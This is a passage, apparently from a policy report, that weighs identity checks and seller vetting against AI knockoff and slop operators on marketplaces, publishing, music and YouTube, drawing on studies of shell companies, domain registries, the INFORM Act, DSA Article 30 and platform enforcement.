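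*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 2010 and 2011 the team made 7,146 approaches to 3,773 providers and received 2,781 replies. About half of the replies asked for photo identification, and only about a quarter asked for a certified copy. Another 27 percent refused the business. The remaining 22 percent, 616 replies, offered a company without asking for any identification.

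Non-replies make these percentages harder to interpret, since some providers may have ignored emails that looked suspicious. If every non-reply counts as a refusal, fewer than 9 percent of approaches led to an offer of an untraceable company. Even so, a customer needed to send only about 11 emails to get an offer, which is little work for someone who publishes ten books a week. The researchers judged providers by their email replies, so some might have asked for documents later, before completing a sale.

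Providers in rich countries were more likely to skip identity checks than those in the offshore centres that rich countries often criticise. A customer had to approach about 10 providers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to find one that asked for no identification, compared with more than 25 offshore. Most American providers didn't reply, but of the 660 replies received, 274 offered a company with no identification and only 62 asked for a photo document.

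Providers also paid little attention to risk. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that providers were less likely to follow the rules when a customer offered to pay extra. Mentioning international law made no significant difference. A shell company also needs a bank account to collect royalties, but a related experiment found that banks, too, treated risky and ordinary customers much the same.

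The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. Ten percent led to an offer that required no identification, up from 8.7 percent, and the share asking for a certified document fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. The two groups of providers differed, so this isn't good evidence that practice got worse. But a decade of new rules on company ownership had produced no visible improvement.

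Findley and colleagues suggest that one possible reason is that governments had set up registers of beneficial owners without checking the entries. The British register, for example, included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Britain began phasing in compulsory identity checks for directors and controlling owners in November 2025.

The United States, by contrast, has cut back its ownership reporting. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the Treasury. In March 2025, the bureau issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies that register to do business in a US state still have to report, and they don't have to name American owners. An operator who forms a company in Wyoming therefore doesn't have to report its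 owner, and anyone trying to trace that operator has to rely on the firm that set up the company or on the company's bank.

A company's registration papers show a platform only that the company exists. To learn who is behind it, the platform has to identify a person, and that person can be a straw too. A shell company costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars, according to Findley and colleagues, which could exceed the $400 in the example. But a $1,000 company that opens ten accounts adds only $100 to the cost of each.

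### What happened when domain names required identification

Domain names provide some of the best evidence on compulsory identification, because several countries introduced it for web addresses and researchers could measure the effects. A registry runs each ending, such as .cn for China, and registrars sell the names. Spammers, and phishers who set up fake websites to steal passwords, need a constant supply of new names because security companies soon block the ones they use.

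For much of 2007 and 2008, a .cn domain name cost one yuan, or 10 to 15 US cents, and spammers bought them in bulk. On 14 December 2009, the Chinese registry began requiring paper applications. Buyers had to hand in a business licence and an identity card, according to Krebs on Security, a news site about cybercrime.

*On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) tracked the domain names that appeared in spam from November 2009 to March 2010, using three collections of spam, a public blocklist and the registration dates of 1,000 names. Spammers almost completely stopped registering .cn names within days. They switched to Russian .ru names, which from mid-January they were registering about as often as they had once registered Chinese ones, and the total volume of spam didn't change.

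The old .cn names kept working, so spammers went on using their stockpile for about six weeks, which gave them time to move. An AI content business would also have time to move if a platform checked only new accounts.

The lowest price of a .cn name rose to 69 yuan, about $10, at around the same time as the identification rule, so the study can't show whether spammers left because of the paperwork, the price or both. The move to Russian domains is clearer. Russia planned a similar identification rule from April 2010, but the security company M86 found in a later August count that a third of the distinct domain names in spam were still .ru, according to eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules*.

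Liu and colleagues also studied the registrar eNom, which began suspending existing names used by illegal online pharmacies in late 2010. Of the 1,223 eNom names that the researchers had found in pharmacy spam, eNom suspended 825, so the spammers lost names they had already paid for. The spammers moved another 151 to other registrars, and the researchers suspect that the spammers had invested most in these. But eNom had sold only 9 percent of the pharmacy names in the sample, and the trade continued elsewhere.

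The Danish registry tightened its identity checks in November 2017, after an analysis had found 3,075 probable scam shops on .dk addresses, or 6.73 percent of all active .dk shops. By the end of March 2018, there were 475, according to *Significantly fewer scam web shops in the .dk zone* by DIFO, the organisation responsible for .dk. DIFO then tightened the checks on foreign customers, and its *More than 3000 suspected scam web shops closed down* puts the number left at about 50, or 0.12 percent.

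Danish buyers prove who they are with the national digital identity, and the registry, now called Punktum dk, looks them up in the state's population or company register. It assesses the risk of each foreign buyer and asks the riskier ones for documents. It also publishes the holder's name unless that person has name and address protection. The registry shut down names whose holders could not or would not identify themselves, so existing scam shops could not fall back on names they had already registered. Foreign holders asked for documents now have 25 days to send them, according to Punktum dk's *Data and ID verification of registrants*, and the registry suspends the name at once if it rejects the documents.

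A fall from 3,075 to about 50 is hard to explain without the checks. But the figures come from the organisation that ran the checks, and they cover only .dk, which isn't enough to work out the overall effect. If the same people reopened 3,000 shops under .com, Danish shoppers might still be somewhat safer, because a .com address may not look as local as a .dk one, but shoppers elsewhere would be no better off.

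ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, funded a broader study, *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025). The study collected 14,474 domain names that phishers had registered and that appeared on blocklists between August 2023 and January 2024. It then compared 1,066 combinations of registrar and domain ending to see which sales practices went with more phishing names.

Each dollar of discount was associated with 49 percent more malicious domain registrations. Sellers that let customers' software create accounts or register domains automatically had about five times as many malicious registrations as those that didn't. Sellers that restricted who could buy had 63 percent fewer, and those that confirmed an email address or phone number before the sale had 70 percent fewer.

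The researchers combined 14 kinds of restriction into one measure, so the 63 percent figure doesn't isolate the effect of identity checks. Besides showing identification, the restrictions included living in the right country and belonging to a particular profession.

The comparison also doesn't adjust for how many names each seller sells, so strict sellers may have fewer phishing names partly because they sell fewer names overall. A second analysis in the same study avoids much of this problem by comparing phishing names with about 15,400 harmless ones. In that analysis, restrictions lowered the odds that a name was malicious by about 19 percent, and confirming an email address or phone number made no measurable difference. This smaller figure is probably the better guide to whether restrictions deter phishers more than honest buyers.

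ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) warns against reading these correlations as causes. It also notes that .dk and .cn both check identity, yet .dk has little abuse and .cn is among the most abused domain endings. So the Chinese rule that drove spammers away in 2009 did not keep abuse away permanently. ICANN attributes the difference between .dk and .cn to how well each registry carries out its checks and to wider conditions in each country.

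### Fewer abuses or the same abuses elsewhere

The difference in abuse between strict and lax sellers can't show how much abuse there would be if every seller were strict. Suppose phishers need 1,000 domain names and choose between two sellers of equal size. They buy 270 from the seller with restrictions and 730 from the one without, so the strict seller has 63 percent fewer. That gap doesn't show whether the phishers would give up or put up with the paperwork and buy 500 from each if the lax seller adopted the same restrictions.

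To measure whether abuse has fallen overall, researchers have to count it in the places where abusers might go next. Liu and colleagues did this for spam and found that it had all moved elsewhere. The Danish registry counted only the shops registered with it. A platform that announces how many accounts it has closed also leaves out abuse elsewhere.

Displacement is easier in some places than in others. A spammer loses almost nothing by changing from .cn to .ru, because people who click on a link rarely care about the ending. An operator who leaves Amazon or Spotify loses the audience there, so a check on those platforms could prevent more harm than the same check on domain names did. Where moving is easy, it makes sense to concentrate checks on the places that accept the most abusers. Five registrars accounted for half of the blocklisted domain names created in 2025, according to CircleID's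 *Cybercriminals Are Driving Significant Domain Name Market Demand*, and at one registrar nearly 88 percent of new names were later blocklisted. Stricter checks at registrars with few abusers would do little about those names.

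## Seller vetting on marketplaces for goods

Seller vetting covers a seller's goods and conduct as well as identity, because the marketplace is deciding whether to let the account trade. Suppose Maya, the student who sold her verified account to an operator, also opens a phone case shop on the operator's behalf. She passes the identity check with her passport. A vetting team would also ask who supplies the cases, how long she has been trading and how many buyers have complained. It would check whether the laptop, bank account or returns address used for the shop is linked to any account the marketplace has banned. Maya has a clean record, but the operator may be running the shop from a laptop that was used for a banned account.

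Supply checks suit branded goods, because an invoice from Nike is good evidence that the shoes are real. They are less effective against AI-made goods, because an operator who copies an illustrator's drawing of a fox onto mugs can produce a genuine invoice from the firm that printed them. The marketplace would have to ask for evidence of where the drawing came from, such as preliminary sketches, but a model can generate those as easily as the finished drawing. For these sellers, complaints and evidence linking them to banned accounts are probably more useful than documents they supply themselves.

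### What the INFORM Consumers Act requires

The INFORM Consumers Act, the main US law on marketplace sellers, took effect on 27 June 2023. It is mostly about identifying sellers, with a little vetting. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act alongside the states, says in its guidance that the Act is meant to deter criminals from selling stolen, counterfeit or unsafe items through marketplaces.

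The duties apply to "high-volume" third-party sellers. A seller is high-volume if it has made at least 200 sales of new or unused consumer products, worth at least $5,000 in total, on one marketplace within any continuous 12 months of the past 24. Sales count only if the marketplace processed the payment. Someone selling $15 mugs qualifies at the 334th sale, because the first 200 bring in only $3,000.

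Within ten days of qualifying, a seller must give the marketplace her name, a tax number, a working email address and phone number, and a bank account number or, if she has no account, the name of the payee. A company must also supply a copy of an identity document for someone acting on its behalf, or of an official record showing its name and address. Individuals don't have to supply copies of any documents. The marketplace then has ten days to verify the information. If a seller sends nothing, the marketplace must notify her and, if she doesn't respond within ten days, suspend her sales until she complies. Sellers must also certify at least once a year that their details are current.

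The statute, which PolicyRisk reproduces in *Collection, Verification, and Disclosure of Information by Online Marketplaces to Inform Consumers*, lets the marketplace choose how to verify a seller's details. The method must reliably show that the details are valid, correspond to the seller or someone acting for the seller, and have not been misappropriated or falsified. Maya's straw account could pass this test because the statute does not require the marketplace to find out who decides what she sells.

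Sellers with at least $20,000 a year in revenue on a marketplace must also disclose a name, a physical address and a means of contact to buyers. The marketplace can put these on the product page, or in both the order confirmation and the buyer's purchase history. But the name can be a trade name, the contact can be the marketplace's own messaging system, and a seller who works from home can ask the marketplace to show only a country and state. A mug seller with $100,000 in sales might appear as "Foxglove Prints, Ohio", with a message box. This pseudonym is traceable because the marketplace has the seller's name and bank details.

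If a seller with this partial disclosure ignores consumers' questions, the marketplace must give notice and then suspend the seller's sales unless the seller agrees to full disclosure. The rule refers to consumers, so the illustrator whose fox is on the mug may have to buy a mug before the rule helps her.

Under the Act, courts can penalize marketplaces up to $53,088 per violation, up from $50,120 when it took effect. State attorneys general can also sue marketplaces, including for damages on behalf of their residents. Sellers risk only suspension, which is a weak sanction for an operator with other accounts.

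Such an operator may never reach the thresholds anyway. If the hypothetical business with 20 accounts sold printed books on a marketplace, each account would take in $1,500 a year, below the $5,000 threshold. The Act would apply to the business only if the marketplace already knew that the accounts belonged to the same operator.

The FTC describes the Act's requirements as a minimum, so a marketplace can check sellers sooner. Brand Protection Professional's *The INFORM Consumers Act as a Brand Protection Tool* points out that a marketplace must in practice either track every seller's sales or apply the rules to everyone. But the Act restricts how marketplaces use data they collect solely to comply with it. A marketplace that needs a bank account number to pay a seller can presumably still compare it with those of banned accounts, but it might not be allowed to do the same with a tax number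 it collected only for the Act.

### Books, files and T-shirts

Only "consumer products" count towards the thresholds. The Act uses the definition in an older law on product warranties, which covers tangible personal property normally used for personal, family or household purposes.

Printed knockoff books are tangible, so they count under the Act if the operator sells them from a marketplace account. They probably don't count if the operator uploads the file to Kindle Direct Publishing and Amazon prints and sells the copies, because Amazon is then the seller and pays the operator a royalty. The Act's definition of third-party selling excludes a marketplace's own sales.

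An ebook is a file, so on an ordinary reading of "tangible," an operator that sold only ebooks would not become a high-volume seller, no matter how many it sold.

Whether seller vetting covers AI-designed merchandise depends on what the buyer receives and from whom. It covers a T-shirt from the operator's own marketplace shop, even if another firm prints it, but not a picture that the buyer downloads and prints at home. It probably doesn't cover a T-shirt from a service that makes and sells shirts itself and pays the designer a royalty.

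### The European rule on traders

Article 30 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires marketplaces to collect a trader's details before letting them sell to consumers in the EU. The requirement has no minimum number of sales, and it covers both products and services, so it can apply to an ebook. Small marketplaces, roughly those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover, are exempt unless they have an exceptionally large number of users.

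The trader must give the marketplace a name, address, phone number and email address, a copy of an identity document or an electronic identification, payment account details, and any entry in a trade register. They must also certify that they will offer only products or services that comply with EU law. The marketplace must make "best efforts" to assess whether this information is reliable and complete, using free official databases or asking for supporting documents. If it has reason to think something is wrong, it must ask the trader to correct it, and suspend the trader if they don't. It keeps the information for six months after its relationship with the trader ends.

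Article 30 requires marketplaces to show buyers the trader's name, contact details and register entry, along with the trader's promise to obey the law. It has no equivalent of the American option to show only a country and state, so it exposes traders who work from home much more than the American rule does.

The wider scope still excludes some operators, because Article 30 concerns traders who contract with consumers through the marketplace. If a reader buys a Kindle book from an Amazon company, that company is the trader. The table applies both laws to the three products.

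| Product and route | INFORM Act | Article 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Printed knockoff from the operator's own marketplace account | Counts towards the thresholds | Applies |
| Printed knockoff that the platform prints and sells | Probably outside | Probably outside |
| Ebook from the operator's own marketplace account | Outside | Applies |
| Ebook that the platform sells | Outside | Probably outside |
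| AI-designed T-shirt from the operator's own marketplace account | Counts towards the thresholds | Applies |
| AI-designed T-shirt that the platform makes and sells | Probably outside | Probably outside |

Coral Hart sells her novels through Amazon's self-publishing service, so both laws probably miss her.

Article 30 of the DSA is also mostly an identification rule. Other articles come closer to vetting by requiring marketplaces to make reasonable efforts to check products at random against official databases of illegal goods, and to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. The database checks won't catch a newly generated knockoff, because no such database will list it.

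### What the Temu case tested

The US government brought the first INFORM case in September 2025, against Temu, a marketplace known for cheap goods from China. Temu, which has a vast number of listings, agreed to pay $2 million. The maximum penalty is $50,120 per violation, so that amount equals the maximum penalty for about 40 violations.

The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment and Other Relief* (2025) alleges that Temu gave shoppers no way to report suspicious activity by phone until January 2024, and hid its online reporting tool behind a small link that was often two screens down the page. Shoppers who reached products through Temu's games allegedly had no reporting tool until November 2024. The complaint also alleges that Temu failed to show sellers' names and addresses clearly, and omitted them entirely from its mobile website until at least September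 2023 and from its games until June 2024.

The complaint doesn't accuse Temu of failing to collect sellers' details or of accepting false ones, so we can't learn from the case whether Temu's verification worked or what verification a court would accept as reliable. Temu settled, so no judge ruled on the disclosure allegations. The court order also imposes reporting, recordkeeping and monitoring duties, according to ArentFox Schiff's *First INFORM Consumers Act Enforcement Action Results in $2 Million Penalty*. Temu told TCPAWorld, in a statement added to *FTC Fines Temu $2 Million in First Ever INFORM Act Enforcement* (2025), that it had worked closely with the agency and made substantial efforts to fix the problems.

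No later INFORM case appears to have tested verification. Texas sued Temu on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Texas Attorney General lawsuit against Temu over alleged deceptive practices*, 2026) and the fashion marketplace Shein the next day (DLA Piper, *Texas AG Sues Shein Over Alleged Deceptive Practices and Data Privacy Risks*, 2026). Both suits rely on the state's law against deceptive trade practices.

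The US Senate has since passed a bill that would let US customs give marketplaces, brands and logistics companies detailed information about shipments of suspected counterfeits, according to Law360's *Senate OKs Bill Letting CBP Share Counterfeit Shipment Data*. A marketplace could then connect a seized parcel to a seller's account. The bill would not help with knockoffs that a domestic printer makes to order.

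### Sellers that a marketplace already knew about

European regulators have imposed much larger fines, though not for breaches of Article 30. In May 2026, the European Commission fined Temu €200 million for poorly assessing the risk of illegal products (*Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). In July it fined AliExpress, the Chinese group Alibaba's international marketplace, €550 million for failing both to assess the risks properly and to reduce them (*Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

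The AliExpress decision is more relevant to vetting. The company had a policy of penalising traders who sold illegal products, but the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that AliExpress enforced it poorly and let such stores stay open. Traders could also avoid product checks by listing goods in the wrong category. Neither failure has much to do with not knowing who the traders were, since AliExpress could have closed those stores without identifying their owners.

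AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and told the Associated Press that it did not reflect the company's "significant, proactive enhancements" (Fortune, 2026).

The European Commission may have come closest to enforcing Article 30 in June 2025, when AliExpress made binding commitments that, according to the Commission, include the traceability of traders. Jahangir (2026), in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, reports that the Commission later found the commitments lacked specific, measurable targets and any outside verification. The Commission has also asked Shein about the traceability of its traders, according to the European Parliament's *Aliexpress, Temu, Shein in the Spotlight*.

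Jahangir also reports that the European Board for Digital Services (2026), a group of national regulators, described sellers who return under new identities after a marketplace removes their products. The Commission cited the same problem in its AliExpress investigation. Sellers were still doing this more than two years after Article 30 took effect, so the rule hasn't stopped the practice. The reports don't show whether the rule has reduced it.

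### What Amazon's figures can show

Amazon publishes the best-known figures on blocked sellers. In its yearly brand protection reports, it reported stopping 6 million attempts by bad actors to create selling accounts in 2020, 2.5 million in 2021, 800,000 in 2022 and 700,000 in 2023. Amazon credits the fall to its checks deterring bad actors, and the timing is consistent with that, since it had begun interviewing prospective sellers by video in 2020. The INFORM Act can't explain much of the fall, because nearly all of it came before the Act took effect.

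The same figures could result from a change in what Amazon counts. Amazon could count 50 applications submitted by a program in one afternoon as 50 attempts or as one. A sign-up page that blocks the program after its first try would also lower the count, even if the same person came back the next day.

The fall in Amazon's blocked attempts could also mean that more bad sellers are getting in. Suppose 1,000 abusive sellers apply one year and the marketplace blocks 900, so 100 get through. The operators then switch to straw accounts, which get through more often, so they need fewer attempts. The next year they submit only 300 applications, and the marketplace blocks 120. Blocked attempts have fallen by 87 percent, about as much as Amazon's did, but the number of abusive accounts getting through has risen from 100 to 180.

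There is no evidence that this happened at Amazon. But a count of blocked attempts leaves out the accounts that passed vetting, which are the ones that harm buyers. Amazon also reports that it seized more than 2 million counterfeit products in 2020 and more than 7 million in 2023. The increase could reflect more counterfeiting or a more thorough search.

To separate these explanations, Amazon could publish how many newly approved accounts it later closed for abuse, how long each had been trading, and how many closed accounts it linked to a straw owner. These figures would still leave out abuse that Amazon never found.

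### Buying the goods to find out

Test purchases avoid some of these problems, because investigators examine what buyers actually receive. In 2018, the US Government Accountability Office, which carries out investigations for Congress, reported on 47 items it had bought from third-party sellers on five popular shopping sites. Twenty were counterfeit, including all the Urban Decay cosmetics but none of the Nike shoes. The investigators chose only four kinds of product, so the 43 percent counterfeit rate can't be generalized to all marketplace goods. The report also predates the INFORM Act by five years, and no comparable official round of test purchases seems to have followed it.

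The European Commission used test purchases in its case against Temu. An independent testing organisation found that a very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, and a high percentage of the baby toys posed medium to high safety risks. Because these tests assessed safety, they would not identify a counterfeit charger that was safe.

No independent study appears to have compared the share of counterfeits on a marketplace before and after it began checking sellers. Such a study wouldn't have to be very expensive. If 10 percent of a product category is counterfeit and checks cut that to 5 percent, about 430 random purchases before the change and 430 after would usually be enough to detect the fall. At $30 an item, the goods would cost about $26,000, plus the cost of examining them. To find out whether counterfeit sales had moved to rival marketplaces, the investigators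 would have to buy from those too.

A counterfeit carries someone's trademark without permission, so even a good study of counterfeits would miss many AI knockoffs. The mug with the copied fox carries no trademark, and neither does a machine-written "workbook" that relies on a bestseller's reputation to sell, unless its cover misuses a protected name. A marketplace could eliminate counterfeits and still be full of such products.

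### Honest sellers who lose their accounts

Sellers have complained for years that marketplaces shut them out by mistake and won't explain why. At a congressional hearing in July 2020, Representative Lucy McBath played a recording of a bookseller who said Amazon had gradually blocked her from selling textbooks, and that more than 500 messages to the company had brought no meaningful answer. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, said he was surprised and this was not how Amazon systematically treated sellers.

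Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had investigated similar complaints a year earlier. Amazon's terms had let it close accounts immediately without giving a reason. Amazon agreed to settle the case by giving 30 days' notice of ordinary terminations and explaining immediate ones. It has since promised some sellers with good records that it won't deactivate their accounts as long as they work with it to fix a problem.

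Marketplaces have a reason to act against sellers before explaining why. A fraudulent seller with 30 days' notice can take a month of orders and ship nothing, and an operator can learn from a detailed explanation which link between accounts exposed them. But the same links can implicate honest people. Two sisters who run separate shops from one laptop look much like one operator with two accounts.

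A mistaken suspension also harms the sisters more than a correct one harms an operator with 20 accounts, because a suspended sister loses all her income from that marketplace while the operator still has 19 accounts. If she opens a new account to keep trading, she looks like a banned seller trying to return. Article 30 gives suspended traders the right to complain to the marketplace, and the DSA also lets them take the dispute to an independent body. The INFORM Act requires marketplaces to give sellers notice and ten days to respond before suspending them for missing information, but it gives sellers no right of appeal.

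## Controls on book, music and video platforms

When someone publishes a novel through Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), Amazon is probably the seller, so the American and European rules on marketplace sellers mostly don't apply. Amazon instead checks authors under its own rules. YouTube and the music streaming services also decide for themselves whom and what to check. All these platforms control payments to uploaders, so they can cut an operator's income without closing the account.

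### Amazon's rules for self-published books

Amazon may ask KDP users to prove their identity when they open an account, or later as a further check against fraud. Amazon's *Verify your identity* describes the steps. The user enters a name, address and date of birth, photographs a passport or driving licence, and may have to take a selfie. Results typically take about 30 seconds. Amazon blocks users from publishing until they pass, and may close the account if they fail or ignore the request. Users who run out of attempts can still contact support.

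Authors can still use pen names. In *What if my account name changes or is different from my ID?*, Amazon tells authors to put their legal name on the account and the pen name in the author field of each book. Amazon can then trace the pen name to the author, although some authors fear exposure even when only Amazon knows who they are.

The check has two gaps that operators with many accounts could exploit. First, Amazon says that it doesn't use the selfie for biometric identification and stores no template of the face. This protects authors' privacy, but Amazon then can't use the selfies to find the same face on 20 accounts. Second, a company only has to verify an "authorized representative", who need not own it or choose its books. Maya, the student with the straw account, could pass either as herself or as the representative of the operator's company.

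Since September 2023, Amazon has also required KDP users to disclose when a model generated a book's text, images or translation, even if they edited the result heavily. They don't have to report using AI only to edit or brainstorm. Amazon doesn't show the answers to shoppers. A false answer gives Amazon a reason to act against an account, but Amazon first has to establish that a model wrote the book, and AI-text detectors are unreliable on some kinds of text.

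In the same month, Amazon limited each account to three new titles a day. Bill Johns works to a limit of ten a week, or 520 a year. Coral Hart's 200 or so novels in a year would fit within that limit on one account. The hypothetical business with 1,000 books would need 100 weeks to upload them all from one account, but five weeks from 20 accounts. The limit therefore constrains large operators only if Amazon can stop them from opening more accounts.

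No one appears to have published a count that shows whether any of these rules reduced knockoffs. Jane Friedman, who reports on the publishing business, assumed that Amazon introduced the identity check because of the growing number of books, often AI-generated, that mimic established authors or bestsellers. Amazon predicted that the check would reduce abuse. But an operator who publishes knockoffs can pass it with a genuine passport, and is then deterred only by the possibility that Amazon could name them to a court. Researchers could measure a rule's effect by taking 100 new bestsellers from before the rule change and 100 from after it, and counting the imitation "workbooks" and "summaries" that appear within a month of each book's release.

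### Who checks the person behind a song

Most musicians can't upload directly to Spotify or Deezer. They go through a distributor, which also collects the royalties and passes on the musician's share. Some distributors charge a flat yearly fee for unlimited uploads. The streaming service has a contract with the distributor, and the distributor has one with the uploader, so the distributor is best placed to ask for a passport. Distributors publish little about how closely they check uploaders' identities. They need somewhere to send the money, but an operator can have it paid into the bank account of someone acting as a front.

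A music service can know who an uploader is without confirming that they are the artist named on the track. The uploader types in an artist's name, and the service may add the track to that artist's existing page. This helps explain how AI-generated covers could end up on the folk singer Murphy Campbell's Spotify profile. In September 2025, Spotify announced that it would require artists and labels to disclose AI use and would filter out impersonation, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. Campbell found the covers about four months later.

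A distributor that earns a fee from each customer has little reason to turn customers away. In 2024, Spotify began charging distributors and labels for tracks with blatantly fake streams, which gives them a reason to check who is uploading. The charge is a private version of the gatekeeper liability Kraakman describes, imposed by contract instead of by law.

Bulk uploads make fake streams less conspicuous, as the law firm Venable (2026) explains. Suppose a service pays $3 per 1,000 streams, and an operator's bots play songs a million times, for $3,000. A million plays of one unknown song would look suspicious, but if the operator has a model make 1,000 songs, each needs only 1,000 plays. Since 2024, Spotify has paid recording royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 streams in the past 12 months, so dividing the plays evenly among more songs would earn nothing there. Many honest musicians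 also lose small sums because of this threshold.

### What happened after Deezer stopped paying for fake streams

Deezer publishes the most detailed figures on AI music. It received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025 and more than 50,000 by that November, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*. The number was 90,000 by July 2026. Uploads grew ninefold over this period even though Deezer removed fraudulent streams from its royalty calculations and kept AI tracks out of its recommendations.

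The measures may still have limited operators' income. In April 2026, AI tracks still drew at most 3 percent of streams, and Deezer judged about 85 percent of those fraudulent, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*. If Deezer's detection is accurate, genuine plays of AI tracks made up less than half a percent of all streams, and Deezer paid for few AI streams beyond those.

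Uploads probably kept rising because operators don't decide separately whether to include Deezer. A distributor can send a song to Deezer and its larger rivals in one delivery, so leaving Deezer out saves the operator nothing. Deezer said in November 2025 that fraud was the main motive for most AI uploads. Testing whether refusing to pay for fake streams deters such operators would require the larger services to refuse as strictly as Deezer does and researchers to track total uploads.

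In July 2026 Deezer went further and announced that it would delete tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody had played for several months (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*). Deleting unplayed songs costs an operator little, because they earn nothing, but it removes the chance that one of them will catch on later. It also removes that chance for new musicians whose songs have no listeners yet.

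Deezer also plans to let users exclude AI music from their searches. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 74 percent of streaming users in eight countries thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while according to Deezer's own data, 57 percent had some. Many listeners apparently can't recognize AI music, so a filter could reduce the number of genuine plays AI producers get. It wouldn't affect bots, which play whatever their owners choose.

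### Hired faces on YouTube

In *Paid actors, AI writing*, an investigation for the news site Semafor, Tani (2026) describes a network of political channels built to earn a share of YouTube's advertising revenue. The hosts, with names such as "William" and "Omar", were actors who seemed to be independent commentators outraged by Democratic politicians. They read scripts apparently written or partly written by a language model. The network drew more than 45 million views.

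Tani traced it to companies run by Caleb Chan, a recent University of Chicago graduate who called the people he paid to appear on camera "ghost creators". One casting notice offered hosts $26 a video. The actor who played William said he was hired through a broker called "Casgains", the name of one of Chan's companies, and didn't know who was paying him. The man who played Omar said the channels were his own and expressed his views, and later stopped responding to questions.

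Researchers at Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made content, spotted the network from public evidence. Ten channels shared a piece of music, and seven shared the phrase "here's the part that should stop you cold". One host's profile linked to another's channel. Semafor then found a Casgains-branded online dashboard that tracked several of the channels under the label "anti-Dem". YouTube could have used better evidence, since it knows where it sends each channel's money and which devices upload the videos.

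YouTube acted within about a day of the article. It told Semafor it had terminated 20 channels for breaking its spam policies: the 13 named in the article and seven related ones (Semafor, *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’*, 2026). Chan had told Tani his company was an independent publisher with more than 50 writers, editors, researchers and hosts, and had denied using AI avatars or spam bots. After the terminations, he confirmed the details of the reporting but called it a "hit piece".

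Closing channels cuts off future income, but an operator who can replace them quickly loses less. Chan posted that he lost 95 percent of his channels in January 2026. In April, he claimed to have more than 106 accounts and said he created two channels a day on average. At that rate, replacing 20 channels would take ten days, but these figures come from promotional posts and may be inflated.

Before a new channel can earn advertising money, YouTube generally requires it to have 1,000 subscribers and either 4,000 hours of viewing in a year or 10 million views of short videos in 90 days. This requirement is similar to the dues imposed on newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's model, but a successful ghost creator can meet it quickly. One of William's videos had more than 474,000 views. If the average viewer watched for five minutes, that video brought in 39,500 hours of viewing. If YouTube paid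 $2 per 1,000 views, it earned about $950, compared with a host's fee of perhaps $26.

In an earlier case, YouTube also took down 13 channels after Indicator reported on false or misleading videos in which police officers got their comeuppance. Other channels had earned money for a long time before YouTube closed them. Screen Culture and KH Studio, which made fake film trailers with AI, had more than a billion views by the time YouTube terminated them in December 2025, according to the OECD's *YouTube Shuts Down AI-Generated Fake Movie Trailer Channels* (2025). DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a coordinated network that made videos about the war in Ukraine. If a platform needs a reporter to find a network, the operator may earn money for months or years first. The reports on these cases don't mention YouTube recovering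 money it had already paid.

### Sixteen large channels and 130,000 small ones

In January 2026, 11 of the 100 most-subscribed AI "slop" channels disappeared from YouTube and five others lost all their videos, according to Net Influencer. The count came from Kapwing, a video-editing company that had listed the 100 channels the year before. The 16 channels had a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views. Kapwing estimated that together they earned about $9.8 million a year, or an average of $610,000 each, using the midpoints of a tracking site's wide estimates.

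These channels averaged 2.2 million subscribers, so an operator can't replace one in a day. Closing a large channel is a serious sanction even if YouTube never learns the operator's name. Chan's network had many smaller channels, so to deter an operator like him, a platform that closes one channel has to find the others too.

Google researchers have described a system that finds and closes groups of channels that mass-produce AI content. In *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) report that it terminated 130,000 channels in 50,000 clusters over six months on an unnamed "major Online Video Platform". According to the full paper, by Mathur, Liu and colleagues, one part of the system uses technical signals and the timing of activity to group accounts that the same person or program probably controls. Another looks for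 signs of mass-produced AI content, such as scripts that follow one template or uploads too frequent for a human to keep up. When both parts flag the same accounts, the system closes clear cases automatically and sends doubtful ones to human reviewers.

This method links accounts without establishing legal identity, and it can catch straw accounts that passed every document check, but it may miss some of an operator's accounts. The average cluster had 2.6 channels, so either most of these operators were small or the system found only parts of larger networks. If an operator has 20 channels that earn the same amount and the system finds three, the operator keeps 85 percent of the income.

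Mathur and colleagues set the threshold for automatic action so that 92 to 95 percent of the content classifier's flags are real violations. The other 5 to 8 percent are wrong, though the requirement that channels belong to a cluster should catch some of those. They also report that fewer than 1 percent of the system's decisions were overturned. Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels* points out that 1 percent of 50,000 clusters is still 500, and that the overturn rate counts only owners who appealed and won. An ordinary media company can also look like a spam network if its channels share templates, equipment and upload times. A channel restored on appeal has still lost views and momentum.

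### Creators who never show their faces

YouTube allows videos made with AI but targets mass-produced content made from templates. Its chief executive, Neal Mohan, wrote in January 2026 that the company would reduce the spread of low-quality AI content by building on its systems against spam and clickbait. According to Fstoppers, videos made with AI can still earn advertising money if a person contributed creatively and the creator disclosed the AI use where required.

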